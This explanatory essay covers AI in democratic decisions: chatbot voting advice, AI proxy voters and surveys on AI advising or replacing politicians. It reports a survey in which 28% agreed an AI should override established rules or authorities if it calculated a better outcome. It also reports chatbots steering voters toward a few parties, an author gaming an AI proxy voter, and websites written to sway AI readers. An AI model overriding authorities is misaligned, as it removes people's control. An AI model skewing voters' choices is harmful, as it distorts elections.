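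An error like this could affect an election more than the same number of bad decisions by individual voters. Suppose 6% of voters ask a chatbot for advice and have views that fit four parties equally well. If they picked among the four at random, each party would get about 1.5% of the national vote from them. If the chatbot always recommends the same party and they all follow its advice, that party gets all 6%.

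The Dutch data protection authority found a similar problem shortly before the October 2025 election. It gave four chatbots the profiles of voters whose views matched particular parties. In 56% of cases, the chatbots' first recommendation was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. The authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice.

Some newer models avoid the problem by declining to choose. When the essayist asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a congressional election in Florida, it would not recommend anyone, but offered to compare the candidates' positions with his values. He complains that it then repeated the candidates' claims, such as a promise to make life more affordable, without checking them against voting records. He thinks an adviser should accept the voter's values and investigate the candidates. That would make the advice more useful, but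 the assistant would have to judge which votes count as evidence of a broken promise, and the candidate's supporters would often disagree.

### Assistants that vote for their owners

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a personal software representative. It would learn its owner's views and vote directly on bills, so people could take part in thousands of decisions they have no time to study. Schneier and Sanders have discussed similarly using AI proxies to represent citizens on many more questions than would fit on a ballot.

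The philosopher Ted Lechterman objects that democracy is more than matching policies to preferences. People partly work out what they want by arguing with each other, and a woman who defends her opinion at a public meeting may change her mind. A proxy that votes according to her existing opinions would skip this step. Hidalgo could reply that most citizens never debate most bills now, and that their elected representatives also guess what they want.

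A proxy would also have to predict its owner's vote well, and even high accuracy might not preserve the majority's choice. Suppose 520 of a town's 1,000 voters want a new swimming pool and 480 do not. If every proxy has a 90% chance of voting as its owner would, about 516 will vote for the pool on average (468 supporters and 48 misread opponents), and it will usually pass. If better proxies read 90% of supporters and 98% of opponents correctly, only about 478 will vote for the pool, and it will fail. The second set of proxies is right about 94% of the time, but it misreads about 52 supporters and only 10 opponents.

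Other people might also manipulate the proxies. According to *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, its author and his colleagues gamed an AI proxy voter in an earlier exercise. He expects parties to start writing their websites for AI systems to read, as they once learned to campaign on television. A misleading website, which a voter can ignore, might sway all of a million copies of the same proxy.

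Few people seem to want an AI to represent them this way. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that surveys people in many countries about AI, asked about 1,000 people how they would use AI in community decisions. About 27% would let an AI represent their arguments, but only 9.5% would be comfortable sending one to a meeting in their place. The question did not mention letting the AI vote.

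### AI advice for politicians

For *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked people in Britain and Japan in November 2024 how much they supported AI that advises politicians and AI that replaces them. Respondents rated each idea from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). The table shows the average ratings for the 990 British and 2,117 Japanese respondents in the analysis.

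| | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Almost half of the British respondents gave the lowest possible rating to AI that only helps with decisions, even though it was described as leading to better ones. Nearly four in five gave that rating to AI that makes the decisions itself.

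In this survey, British respondents who trusted the government were more willing to let members of parliament use AI, but trust made no significant difference to whether respondents would let AI take over. In Japan, people who trusted the government were more favourable to both. These results don't fit the common explanation that people support AI in politics because they distrust politicians. Perhaps people who distrust politicians also expect them to misuse the software.

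Respondents who felt they knew how AI could help them personally were more supportive in both countries, especially in Japan. This fits the prediction that people who use AI privately will come to accept it in public decisions. But the survey can't show whether the feeling came before the support, and Margalit and Raviv found that personal experience with an algorithm had no detectable effect on people's views about its use in government.

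Haesevoets and colleagues found that people preferred roughly 75% human input and 25% AI input in public decisions. The effect of this split would depend on the decision. A minister estimating how many nurses a region needs can give her own figure three-quarters of the weight. If she is deciding whether to close a hospital and has three votes to the program's one, the program can never change the result. If three people and a program each have one vote, the program could turn a 2–1 majority into a tie.

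In Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the researchers tested how people's views change when they learn about the drawbacks. They gave 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of how the government handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Some read that officials did the work. Others read that AI did it and brought benefits, and some of these also read a paragraph about one of three risks:

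- Officials could lose the skills to manage without the AI.
- People might be unable to challenge its decisions effectively.
- Nobody could properly see how it reached them.

Reading about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a 7-point scale, but it also strengthened people's feeling that they were losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.5. Reading about any one of the three risks as well as the benefits raised that feeling to about 5.4 and lowered trust below the level for officials. About two-thirds or more of the participants who read about both wanted the state to use less AI.

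Wuttke and his colleagues call this "failure by success". A government could win support with faster services, use AI more widely as a result, and then lose that support as people noticed what they had given up. The experiment shows that people dislike these risks when they read about them, but it may overstate how much of the reaction is about AI. No participants read a warning that human officials can also be hard to challenge or understand, so the researchers could not compare reactions to these flaws in AI and in human officials.

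More than four in ten people surveyed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, thought AI could help governments improve services or cut costs. Fewer were confident that governments would provide safeguards such as fairness, privacy and human oversight (OECD, *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard*, 2026).

### AI in place of politicians

In January 2019, researchers at Spain's IE University polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries. A quarter said they would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Almost six years later, the British respondents surveyed by Pickering and colleagues overwhelmingly rejected the idea. The wording of the questions may help explain the difference. The 2019 question compared AI with politicians, so people could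 choose AI to show their dislike of politicians, while Pickering and colleagues asked people to support or oppose AI's role on its own.

In the 2020 survey, 51% of Europeans supported replacing only some members of parliament with an algorithm. A person might accept a few algorithms in a parliament of several hundred people and still refuse to let algorithms run the country.

The most widely quoted figure is more recent and comes from the Collective Intelligence Project. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Its review of the year, *Democracy and AI*, makes the much stronger claim that 58% agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives.

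The second version is almost certainly a mistake. The organisation's summary of the index, *How the World Lives with AI*, gives 58% as the figure for trust and says that 37% agreed when asked directly whether AI could make better decisions. The organisation's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* puts agreement with the direct question at 38% and says it has held steady in every round. In the latest round it was 36.6%.

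Even the index's wording may overstate the result. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that the organisation asked how far people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests. Slachmuijlder (2025), in *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, reports that in one round 58% trusted their chatbot in this sense and 28% trusted elected officials. The 58% figure was therefore probably at first the share who trusted chatbots at all. With these totals, as few as 30% of people might trust chatbots but not officials. Some people who trust both, or neither, might still rate chatbots higher, so the totals can't show how many people trust chatbots more than officials.

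Other summaries of these surveys report trust in chatbots at 50% (*People are relying on AI for emotional support*, which combines three rounds), 55% (the index) and 57% (Gunz, 2026, in *Computer says yes*). Every summary that compares the two shows much more trust in chatbots than in elected politicians, so the ranking is more reliable than any one percentage.

### Who took part in the surveys

The ranking comes from an unusual group of people. The organisation recruits about 1,000 participants for each round through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online research. Prolific balances the sample by region and population size, but in the latest round 67% of participants were under 35, and they tended to live in cities and spend a lot of time online. People without reliable internet access could not take part.

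The organisation describes the latest round as a structured dialogue rather than a nationally representative poll, although its index refers to "a representative sample of the globe". The difference matters because young people use chatbots more, so the sample's age mix can affect the result. If 65% of people under 35 and 45% of older people trust chatbots, overall trust would be 58% in a sample with 67% under 35, and 53% in one with 40% under 35. In this example, a majority still trusts chatbots after correcting for age, but might not if people who are never online were included.

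### Trusting a chatbot without letting it decide

In the Collective Intelligence Project's latest round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, support fell quickly as AI took over more of a community decision.

| Role for AI | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Sending a report on how a decision would affect the household (would make them more likely to take part) | 77.2% |
| Helping people understand the issues while they decide (preferred option) | 49.7% |
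| Writing a person's arguments | 30.6% |
| Representing those arguments | 26.6% |
| Finding common ground that becomes the basis for new rules | 13.5% |
| Attending a meeting in a person's place | 9.5% |
| Deciding on people's behalf (preferred option) | 3.7% |

The questions took different forms, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be explained by the form of the questions.

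Some reporting has blurred the difference between wanting AI's help with a decision and letting AI make it. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) describes people who would like AI to help them with decisions about local services, then asks in an alarmed tone whether they would rather let an AI agent set tax policy and issue building permits. It later reports that only 3.7% would let AI make the choice.

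Although 36.6% of people said AI could make better decisions than their representatives, only 3.7% chose to let it make community decisions. At most about one in ten of those who thought AI would do better therefore preferred to hand these decisions over to it. This is partly a rejection of machines, since about three in ten of the 12% who were willing to let someone else decide picked AI and the rest chose a human. But many people also wanted more of a say and did not want to hand decisions over to anyone. Only 8.4% chose a human who would decide for them, even though voters in a representative democracy do this at every election.

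People may also value making a decision themselves even if a machine would make it better, as Raz's exception allows. When the researchers asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 71% still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 66% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Participants widely endorsed one explanation that better software would not address, which was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

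"Trust" can also mean something quite limited. A person who trusts a chatbot to act in her best interests may be thinking of the time it helped her write a letter to her landlord. The chatbot had nothing to gain by misleading her, and she could read the letter before sending it. A politician has to balance her interests against other people's, so even an honest one will sometimes disappoint her. In an earlier round, about eight in ten people wanted AI to ask permission before taking high-stakes actions such as handling money, even if this made it slower.

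People are more willing to delegate routine decisions, particularly if the alternative is tedious. A third of participants would prefer a quick answer from an AI applying existing rules to a longer meeting in person. In another 2025 result, 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. People may find this easier to accept in the abstract, when they are told the outcome is better, than in a dispute with their neighbours over a new road.

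These questions all cover what people would knowingly hand over. A voter who asks an assistant only for information can still hand over more than she intends, because the assistant selects which facts to show her and which sources to rely on. If a Japanese voter asks a chatbot to explain a defence bill and it treats the Communist Party's newspaper as independent reporting, she could follow the party's advice while believing she had made up her own mind.
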